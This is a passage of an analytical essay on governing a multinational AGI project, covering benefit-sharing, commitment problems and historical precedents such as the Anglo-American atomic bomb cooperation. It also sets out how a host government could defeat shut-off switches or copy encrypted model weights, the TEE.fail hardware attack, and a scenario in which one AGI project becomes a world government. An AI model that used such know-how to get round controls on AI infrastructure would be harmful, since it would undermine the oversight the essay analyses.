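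Nuclear power is the closest precedent. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections and promise not to acquire them. In return, members agree to help one another with peaceful nuclear technology. Nearly every country has joined, and only nine now have nuclear weapons. It is unclear how much the technical help contributed to this, since many countries also had alliances or other reasons not to build a bomb.

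Peaceful assistance can also backfire. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes in the 1950s. Supplier countries responded by tightening their export rules, even though India had not signed the treaty. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* notes a continuing debate about whether the system built around the International Atomic Energy Agency has done more harm than good. Dennis and colleagues add that non-nuclear countries increasingly resent the inequality the system preserves.

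The nuclear agency can help a hospital treat cancer with radiation with little risk of spreading weapons, because radiotherapy does little to help anyone make a bomb. A narrow model that reads medical scans is similarly safe to share. A general-purpose model is more like a plant that can make both reactor fuel and bomb material, except that inspectors would find it harder to tell how the model was being used. Negotiators who cite the nuclear bargain as a success should therefore offer narrow tools first.

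### Rivals who care about the gap

Suppose a deal would give the United States $9 trillion and China $1 trillion. Both would be richer, but the gap between them would grow by $8 trillion. China might reject the deal for that reason if it expected a conflict. Similarly, the country in the lead might refuse to share anything that would help its rival catch up.

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a pact in which a country that is behind gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries. Each side complies because it gains more than it would by breaking the pact. But when being first is very valuable, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the countries is neither too small nor too large. Nobody knows whether China's lag of six or seven months would meet that condition.

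Sharing AI itself could even start a race. *Safety Not Guaranteed* presents a model in which a country that is behind waits until it catches up before using a risky technology, provided it is only moderately hostile to its rival or is not very capable. Giving that country better AI might remove its reason to wait. Members would do better to share things that have little to do with the race, such as medicines, income or defences against cyberattacks. Dennis and colleagues mention that the United States already gives satellite-tracking data to other governments, including China's, to prevent collisions in space.

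*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports the case for reassuring followers. Participants in a simulated race were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind, and they also responded to their opponent's last move. A laboratory game is weak evidence about governments, but the result fits the worry that a desperate follower takes more risks. It does not show how large a payment would change a follower's decision.

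### Countries that benefit without paying

Forethought's ban on AI-related trade with countries that break the project's rules would work best for products the project could control, such as access to a model on its own computers. It would hardly work for scientific discoveries that anyone could copy. A cure for a disease, for example, would help countries that had broken the rules as well as those that had kept them.

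Rich countries may also each leave the others to pay. In 2023 only five of 31 wealthy donors exceeded the UN's target of giving 0.7 percent of national income in aid, according to Dennis and colleagues. Forethought's free shares would avoid yearly arguments over budgets because the recipients would own part of the project. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes taxing the use of AI in a way that also benefits countries without advanced chips. Those countries could then raise money without relying on donors. However, the tax might make AI more expensive for their citizens, and the US government has threatened tariffs over foreign taxes on digital services.

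The Nagoya Protocol of 2010 lets countries set terms for foreign researchers who want their plants, microbes or other genetic resources, and claim a share of the benefits. But companies can often avoid these terms by using genetic sequences from public databases instead of collecting samples, which the protocol did not clearly cover. In 2024 governments agreed that large companies using such data should pay 1 percent of their profits or 0.1 percent of their revenue into a fund, but payment is voluntary. Countries that hoped to charge AI developers for text or medical data would face the same problem once the data was online.

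COVAX, set up in 2020 to buy covid vaccines for the whole world, suffered from a different kind of self-interest. Rich countries supported it but bought most of the early doses for themselves under separate contracts. In spring 2021 India, home to COVAX's main supplier, held back exports to vaccinate its own people. COVAX had planned to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered less than half of that. By the time it closed at the end of 2023, it had delivered nearly two billion. Those doses saved many lives, but many people got them late.

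AI chips could be just as scarce in a crisis. In a war or after a cyberattack, the countries hosting the project's data centres would probably serve themselves first. COVAX suggests that other countries should get their own working copies of the model before a shortage begins, because a promise of equal access is hardest to keep when everyone wants the same thing at once.

### What would settle the disagreement

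The most direct test of a leader's willingness to share would be whether it commits to a binding percentage of the profits. The model above would look too pessimistic if the United States signed a treaty that gave other countries even 1 percent of the profits from AGI, with payments starting before AGI arrived. It would look about right if the United States offered only aid budgets and discounts that it could cancel each year.

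Paying China not to race is harder to test. The two governments could try a small exchange, such as a verified limit on one kind of dangerous training in return for medical models or a share of some revenue. If China accepted and inspectors found no cheating for several years, a larger bargain would be more plausible. If it refused even a generous offer, that would suggest it cared more about the gap than the money.

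Knowing whether secure sharing is technically possible would also help. Several governments could test this by trying to break the restrictions on a chip built for secure sharing, with full access to the hardware. If they all failed, members could share capable models even without being able to take them back. If one succeeded, members would have to choose between access that the project could cut off and weights that anyone could misuse.

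## Keeping members in the project and its secrets safe

A promised share of the profits is worth little if the country that hosts the project's computers can stop paying. Partners in a joint project would hand over money, chips and researchers before AGI existed, but the benefits would come later, when the host might no longer need their contributions. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which both sides would gain from a deal but the stronger side cannot make its promise believable.

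Let *V* be the value of AGI, *s* the share of it that the host has promised to others, and *P* the damage they could do if the host broke its word. A purely selfish host keeps the promise only while

*sV* < *P*

Under Forethought's plan, 48 percent of the profits would go to shareholders other than the United States. If AGI made $10 trillion in profit, the United States could gain $4.8 trillion by keeping all of it. At present, its partners could threaten to withhold chipmaking machines and memory. But AGI might help the United States make its own, so that threat could weaken just as the profits arrived.

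How much leverage partners lost over the host would depend on how powerful the first AGI became. In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) describe an extreme case in which the first project quickly automates 99 percent of the economy, disarms every other military without bloodshed and effectively becomes a world government. Partners could then do almost nothing if the host cheated. In another of their scenarios, competitors soon catch up and little changes, so the host would still need trade and allies.

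A host could also cheat without openly leaving the project. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) lists ways a leading AI state could exploit countries that depend on it, such as restricting service, holding back its best systems or imposing worse terms of trade. Or the host could accept the wording of a promise but dispute its meaning, as the United States did with Britain after 1945.

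### Britain's share of the atomic bomb

Britain had the lead at first. In 1940 two refugee physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, worked out that a moderate amount of uranium-235 would make a bomb, and by July 1941 a British committee had set out how to build one. According to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, President Roosevelt then proposed a joint project, but the British were unenthusiastic because they thought they were ahead. Churchill's adviser Lord Cherwell had warned that whoever owned a uranium enrichment plant could dictate terms to the world, and he did not want to be at the mercy of even a neighbour he trusted.

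Britain's lead did not last. It could not spare the steel or skilled workers for even a pilot plant, and in July 1942 the minister in charge, Sir John Anderson, called Britain's early research "a dwindling asset". By the time he proposed closer cooperation in August, the US Army had taken over the American project, and the Army soon restricted the exchange of information. In *The British Mission*, Fakley (1983) thinks the Americans probably no longer expected Britain to contribute anything useful.

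Churchill and Roosevelt restored cooperation with the *Quebec Agreement* (1943). Each country promised not to use the bomb against the other, and to get the other's consent before using it against anyone else or sharing information about it. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would oversee the work. Scientists working on the same problem would exchange information fully, but information about large plants would need special arrangements. Churchill also let the American president decide what commercial benefits Britain would get after the war.

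The British scientists who went to America joined a project expected to cost over $1 billion, while Britain was spending about half a million pounds a year. About 35 of them worked on uranium at Berkeley and 19 at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Six led joint groups there, and James Tuck suggested the explosive lenses that helped compress the bomb's core evenly. But none of the British scientists joined the groups that prepared plutonium. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, praised their contribution but said the United States could have managed without them.

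Britain obtained two more promises. In September 1944 Roosevelt agreed that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat until both countries chose to end it, but he told nobody in his government. In November 1945 President Truman signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation" with Britain and Canada. Prime Minister Clement Attlee then asked for help building plants, and Truman answered that the phrase covered only basic science. Arneson, in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, an internal State Department history, reports that Truman explained that nobody had told him it meant more.

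In August 1946 the McMahon Act made it a crime, punishable by death, to pass on restricted atomic information. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada had helped supporters of secrecy. The Senate had also never seen the Quebec Agreement, and Senator Brien McMahon told Churchill in 1952 that if it had, "there would have been no McMahon Act", according to the encyclopaedia article *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*.

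Britain still had uranium ore that the Americans needed. Under an arrangement from July 1946, it received half of all new ore, which piled up in Britain while the American programme ran short. In January 1948 the British gave up most of this ore and the Quebec Agreement, which had given them a veto over the use of the bomb. In return, the Americans agreed to exchange information in nine areas, which they then interpreted more narrowly than Britain wanted. When Britain pressed for complete collaboration in 1949, the United States already had the ore and was free of the veto.

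By then Britain was secretly building its own bomb. It tested one in October 1952 and decided in 1954 to develop a hydrogen bomb. When the Soviet Sputnik satellites alarmed the US government in 1957, Prime Minister Harold Macmillan persuaded President Eisenhower to pool their efforts again. Congress changed the law, and in 1958 the two countries signed a new agreement covering nuclear weapons and naval propulsion. The two countries were still using it nearly 65 years later, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The Mutual Defense Agreement*. Fakley writes that by 1958 their weapons technology had become remarkably similar.

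The United States did keep its most important promise, never to use the bomb against Britain. But it shared its weapons knowledge only after Britain had built its own weapons without it, and partners shut out of an AGI project might not have 12 years to catch up. A public treaty would be harder to forget than Roosevelt's secret note, though a later Congress could still override it by law. The clearest lesson comes from the uranium deal, which shows that countries in the chip supply chain should not trade away a scarce supply for information or access they will receive only later.

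### Klaus Fuchs

Klaus Fuchs, one of the 19 Britons at Los Alamos, was a Soviet spy. He had been a communist in Germany before he fled to Britain in 1933, and he offered his services to the Russians in 1942, according to the National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs, atom spy*. Groves had accepted Britain's assurance that its security service had cleared the whole mission. In 1944 a British officer advised against telling the Americans about Fuchs's "proclivities", BBC News reported after the files became public.

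Fuchs confessed in January 1950 and received the maximum sentence of 14 years, according to MI5's *Klaus Fuchs*. Brown thinks Fuchs's information largely explains how the Soviet Union could test the type of bomb it did as early as 1949. His exposure ended the little remaining chance of a joint Anglo-American programme.

The case shows the danger of relying on each member to vet its own people, since a government may hide embarrassing facts to keep its place in the project. A single security staff could vet everyone in an AGI project instead. The case is weaker evidence that the Americans would have kept the secret if they had worked alone, because American citizens at Los Alamos, including Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, also spied for the Soviet Union.

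### Data centres in several countries

Forethought proposes putting half the project's computing power in the United States and half in other founding countries. If the other eight founders divided their half equally, each would have 6.25 percent of the total. If the United States seized the machines on its territory, the partners could keep their own, and both sides would lose something in a split.

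No group of governments has such an arrangement in 2026. American companies already run data centres in many allied countries, but they also own the machines and control the software. A host trying to defeat the arrangement could take over its own half of the project, commandeer private chips and stop sending spare parts abroad. If it could still double its computing power every nine months, as the industry now does, it would replace the missing half in that time. Its partners could slow this by withholding chips.

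The partners' half would also be of limited use unless each country had a copy of the model, which would make theft easier.

### Shut-off switches

Forethought would also give the leaders of all the founding countries access to switches that could shut down the data centres. The simplest design sends a command to stop, but a host could block it by cutting the connection. Bostrom's design stops the machines whenever they don't receive permission to keep running, so cutting the connection would also stop them.

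Finke cites similar proposals in which countries hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure. He hopes governments will build such a system, but in his analysis he assumes that they don't have this power and that reputation is the main reason to obey an agreement. Some parts of the technology exist. For example, modern AI chips can prove which software they are running. But Nvidia said in 2025 that its chips had no kill switches and should not have them, and no government has publicly claimed to have one for another country's AI data centre.

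A host with physical control of the machines could replace the parts that check for permission, or move the model to other machines without them. If the system were well designed, either might take weeks. That would give the partners some warning, but they would still need a way to respond.

Britain faced a similar choice over American nuclear weapons on its territory. The two governments had agreed that using the weapons would be a "joint decision". In the early 1980s, opponents in Parliament wanted a "dual key" for new American cruise missiles, so that Britain could physically prevent a launch. Margaret Thatcher's government instead updated the written promise in 1983, according to the National Security Archive. AGI partners would ask for more than those opponents did, because they would want dual keys for machines on American soil.

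### Dividing the weights

Under Forethought's plan, the project would encrypt the model's weights and distribute parts to the nine founders. Six of them would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the model. It would be easier to encrypt the whole file and divide only the key.

A method called secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, shows how this could work. Suppose the key is the number 7, and any two of three members should be able to recover it. The project picks a line that starts at 7, such as

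*y* = 7 + 3*x*

It gives the members the values at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two members can draw the line through their points and follow it back to 7. One member alone learns nothing about the key, because a line through a single point could start anywhere. For six members out of nine, the project would use a curve that takes six points to determine. (Real systems use a kind of arithmetic that hides the key more thoroughly.)

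The method is reliable, and ICANN, which coordinates the internet's address system, already uses it to divide a backup key among seven people around the world, any five of whom can restore it. But ICANN rarely needs that key, whereas an AI project would run its model all day. Chips must decrypt the weights to run the model, and a host that controls the building could try to copy the weights while they are decrypted.

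Some chips protect data while they work on it. In October 2025, academics showed that this protection can fail. Their attack, TEE.fail, used cheap equipment attached to a server's memory to steal secret keys from protected Intel and AMD processors. A government would have far better equipment. Splitting the running model between countries, as Orion's developers split theirs between sites, would keep any one host from copying all of it, but would slow the model down.

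Forethought recommends dividing the weights only "if technically feasible", and its draft treaty mentions neither the divided weights nor the switches. Partners would need both in the treaty before they paid. Even then, a host that lost the weights would still have its researchers, who could train a replacement model if they had enough chips.

### Offers, threats and money paid in advance

Members of a project without the United States would have no American host to fear, but Washington could try to break the project up. Leicht imagines it offering one close ally, perhaps Britain, huge investments in data centres and a broad exemption from export controls. He also expects pressure over trade and military cooperation. ECFR's *Capability club* says the United States has already used its technological dominance to demand trade and regulatory concessions from Britain.

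*Digital swing states*, an opinion column in the Hindustan Times, takes the opposite view, arguing that a bloc's market and research base would be too large to bully and that members could threaten to switch to models with published weights. This argument is more convincing if members respond together, as EU countries can under a 2023 law that lets the EU retaliate when another country puts economic pressure on a member. A wider coalition could also compensate members for American tariffs, but money would be a poor substitute for American military protection.

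Leicht proposes that members irrevocably commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure at the start. Suppose the EU, Canada and Australia divided his $500 billion budget in proportion to GDP. Canada would owe about 9 percent, or $46 billion. If it could leave before paying anything, it would save all of it and could also accept whatever Washington offered. If it had already put 60 percent of its share into a fund it could not withdraw from, it would save only $18 billion by leaving.

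The fund would need an independent manager and rules that no single government could change. EFAI is the nearest European example in 2026, but it still relies largely on pledges. A country could also seize a fund on its territory. Western governments have already frozen foreign money, including about $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022.

An irrevocable treaty would be weaker than an irrevocable payment. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke quotes, generally bars withdrawal from a treaty that has no exit clause. But it makes an exception for some fundamental and unforeseen changes in circumstances, and a government might claim that AGI was one. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons, though the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal.

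If the United States hosted the project, it would be a mistake for its partners to pay in advance. Doing so would keep them from leaving, but they could no longer withhold money if the host cheated. They would do better to pay in instalments, each after the host had kept a particular promise, such as installing the switches or handing over a working copy of the model.

Negotiating all this could be expensive. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* estimates that every six months of delay would add about $100 billion to the cost of a middle-power project. At that rate, a year spent negotiating the commitment fund would add about $200 billion to a $500 billion project.

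### Security and speed

An AGI project would be reckless to share technical information as freely as Intelsat did. Critics of the comparison think a multinational project might be unable to stop its technology from spreading, and that this could be reason enough to reject such a project. Supporters of the project would admit few members, require strict security from every member and contractor, and share only some of the information. They also think some spread could be good because it would make it harder for one government to hold all the power.

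Suppose each country with a copy of the weights has a 5 percent chance of losing it to spies in a given year, and the risks are independent. With nine such countries, the chance of at least one theft is

1 − 0.95⁹ = 37 percent

The figures are invented, but they show why Forethought wants to divide the weights. A single national project would have only one country to protect, but if the other eight countries would build their own frontier models without a joint project, spies would have just as many targets and the developers would also be racing one another.

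Decisions would probably be slower with nine governments. Britain and the United States were only two, and they still lost about a year of full cooperation on the atomic bomb between the breakdown of 1942 and the Quebec Agreement of 1943. An AGI project might have to decide within hours whether to stop a dangerous training run.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* is about an American project, but several of its ideas would suit a joint one. Technical staff as well as leaders could order an emergency pause, and developers would have to make a positive case for safety before each new stage. A board of technical experts would approve new training runs. Urgent warnings could travel through a system like CRITIC, which American intelligence agencies set up in 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours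 to less than one.

A joint project could let any founder pause a run for a few days but require a vote to keep it stopped. The project could then respond quickly in an emergency without giving one government a permanent veto. The board would be harder to copy because each founding country might have to pass a law before accepting the board's decisions.

More governments could also prevent abuse. MacAskill and Hadshar suppose, purely for illustration, that a democratic leader has a 20 percent chance of having authoritarian ambitions. If four leaders had to conspire to seize control, the chance that all four would want to is

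0.2⁴ = 0.16 percent

This calculation assumes that the leaders' ambitions are independent, but the same political movement could win elections in several allied countries. Replying to MacAskill and Hadshar, a reader named Ebenezer Dukakis argued that global institutions should guard against such correlated failures. The calculation also depends on the safeguards, because if the host can seize the data centres and copy the weights, its leader doesn't need the other leaders' support.

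MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge another drawback, which is that outsiders might have less power to restrain a coalition. Other countries might restrain a national project by threatening war or withholding parts for chips. A coalition that included the whole chip supply chain would have less to fear from such threats, so it would need stronger internal checks.

### Finding a secret project

Members would also have to trust one another not to build a second AGI project in secret. About 10,000 of Nvidia's Rubin chips would be enough to break the training limit in Forethought's treaty within three months. Leicht's estimate of five to six gigawatts for three million chips comes to about 1.8 kilowatts per chip, so 10,000 chips would need

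10,000 × 1.8 kW = 18 megawatts

That is about a three-hundredth of the power for his whole project. A cluster of that size could look like an ordinary data centre from outside. A project with millions of chips would be much harder to hide, because it would need huge buildings, new power lines and a large share of the world's chip supply.

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that independent auditors can verify limits on how companies develop frontier AI. Such audits would help with data centres that members had declared, but auditors would have to find undeclared ones before they could inspect them. Records of chip sales could help with the search, but Epoch AI's highest estimate of the computing power smuggled into China is more than five times its lowest, so existing records can leave very large quantities unaccounted for.

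The United States would be the hardest member to check, since it has most of the world's AI computing power and could borrow chips from its own companies. The project's security rules might help it hide a second laboratory, because researchers who could not discuss their work with foreigners would find it harder to report one. *Safety Features* recommends one division to track foreign AI projects and another to develop verification technology, including controls built into chips. Allies would need similar teams, with permission to inspect American sites.

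Britain's bomb programme shows how long an ally can keep such a secret. The government approved it in January 1947 without telling its main economic ministers. Donald Maclean, a Soviet spy who handled atomic affairs at the British embassy, eventually told the joint atomic committee in Washington about it.

### Tests that governments could run

Governments could test the switches and divided weights on an older model in a working data centre. They would give teams of engineers full physical control for several months and ask them to keep the machines running without permission, or to copy the weights. If well-funded teams from several countries failed, partners could rely on these safeguards much more than they can now. If a team succeeded within days, the safeguards would give partners little more than a warning, and they should keep their own copies of the model or their hold over chip supplies.

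Governments could also test how well they can detect hidden chips. One would hide a cluster of 10,000 chips on its territory while the others looked for it using satellite pictures and records of electricity use and chip sales. A few such exercises would show how low a treaty could set its training limit before cheating became easy.

Loyalty under pressure is harder to test in advance. The best evidence for a coalition would be a member turning down a valuable American offer after paying into a common fund. For a project led by the United States, a better test would be whether Congress approved foreign control over data centres on American soil, and whether the next president left it in place.
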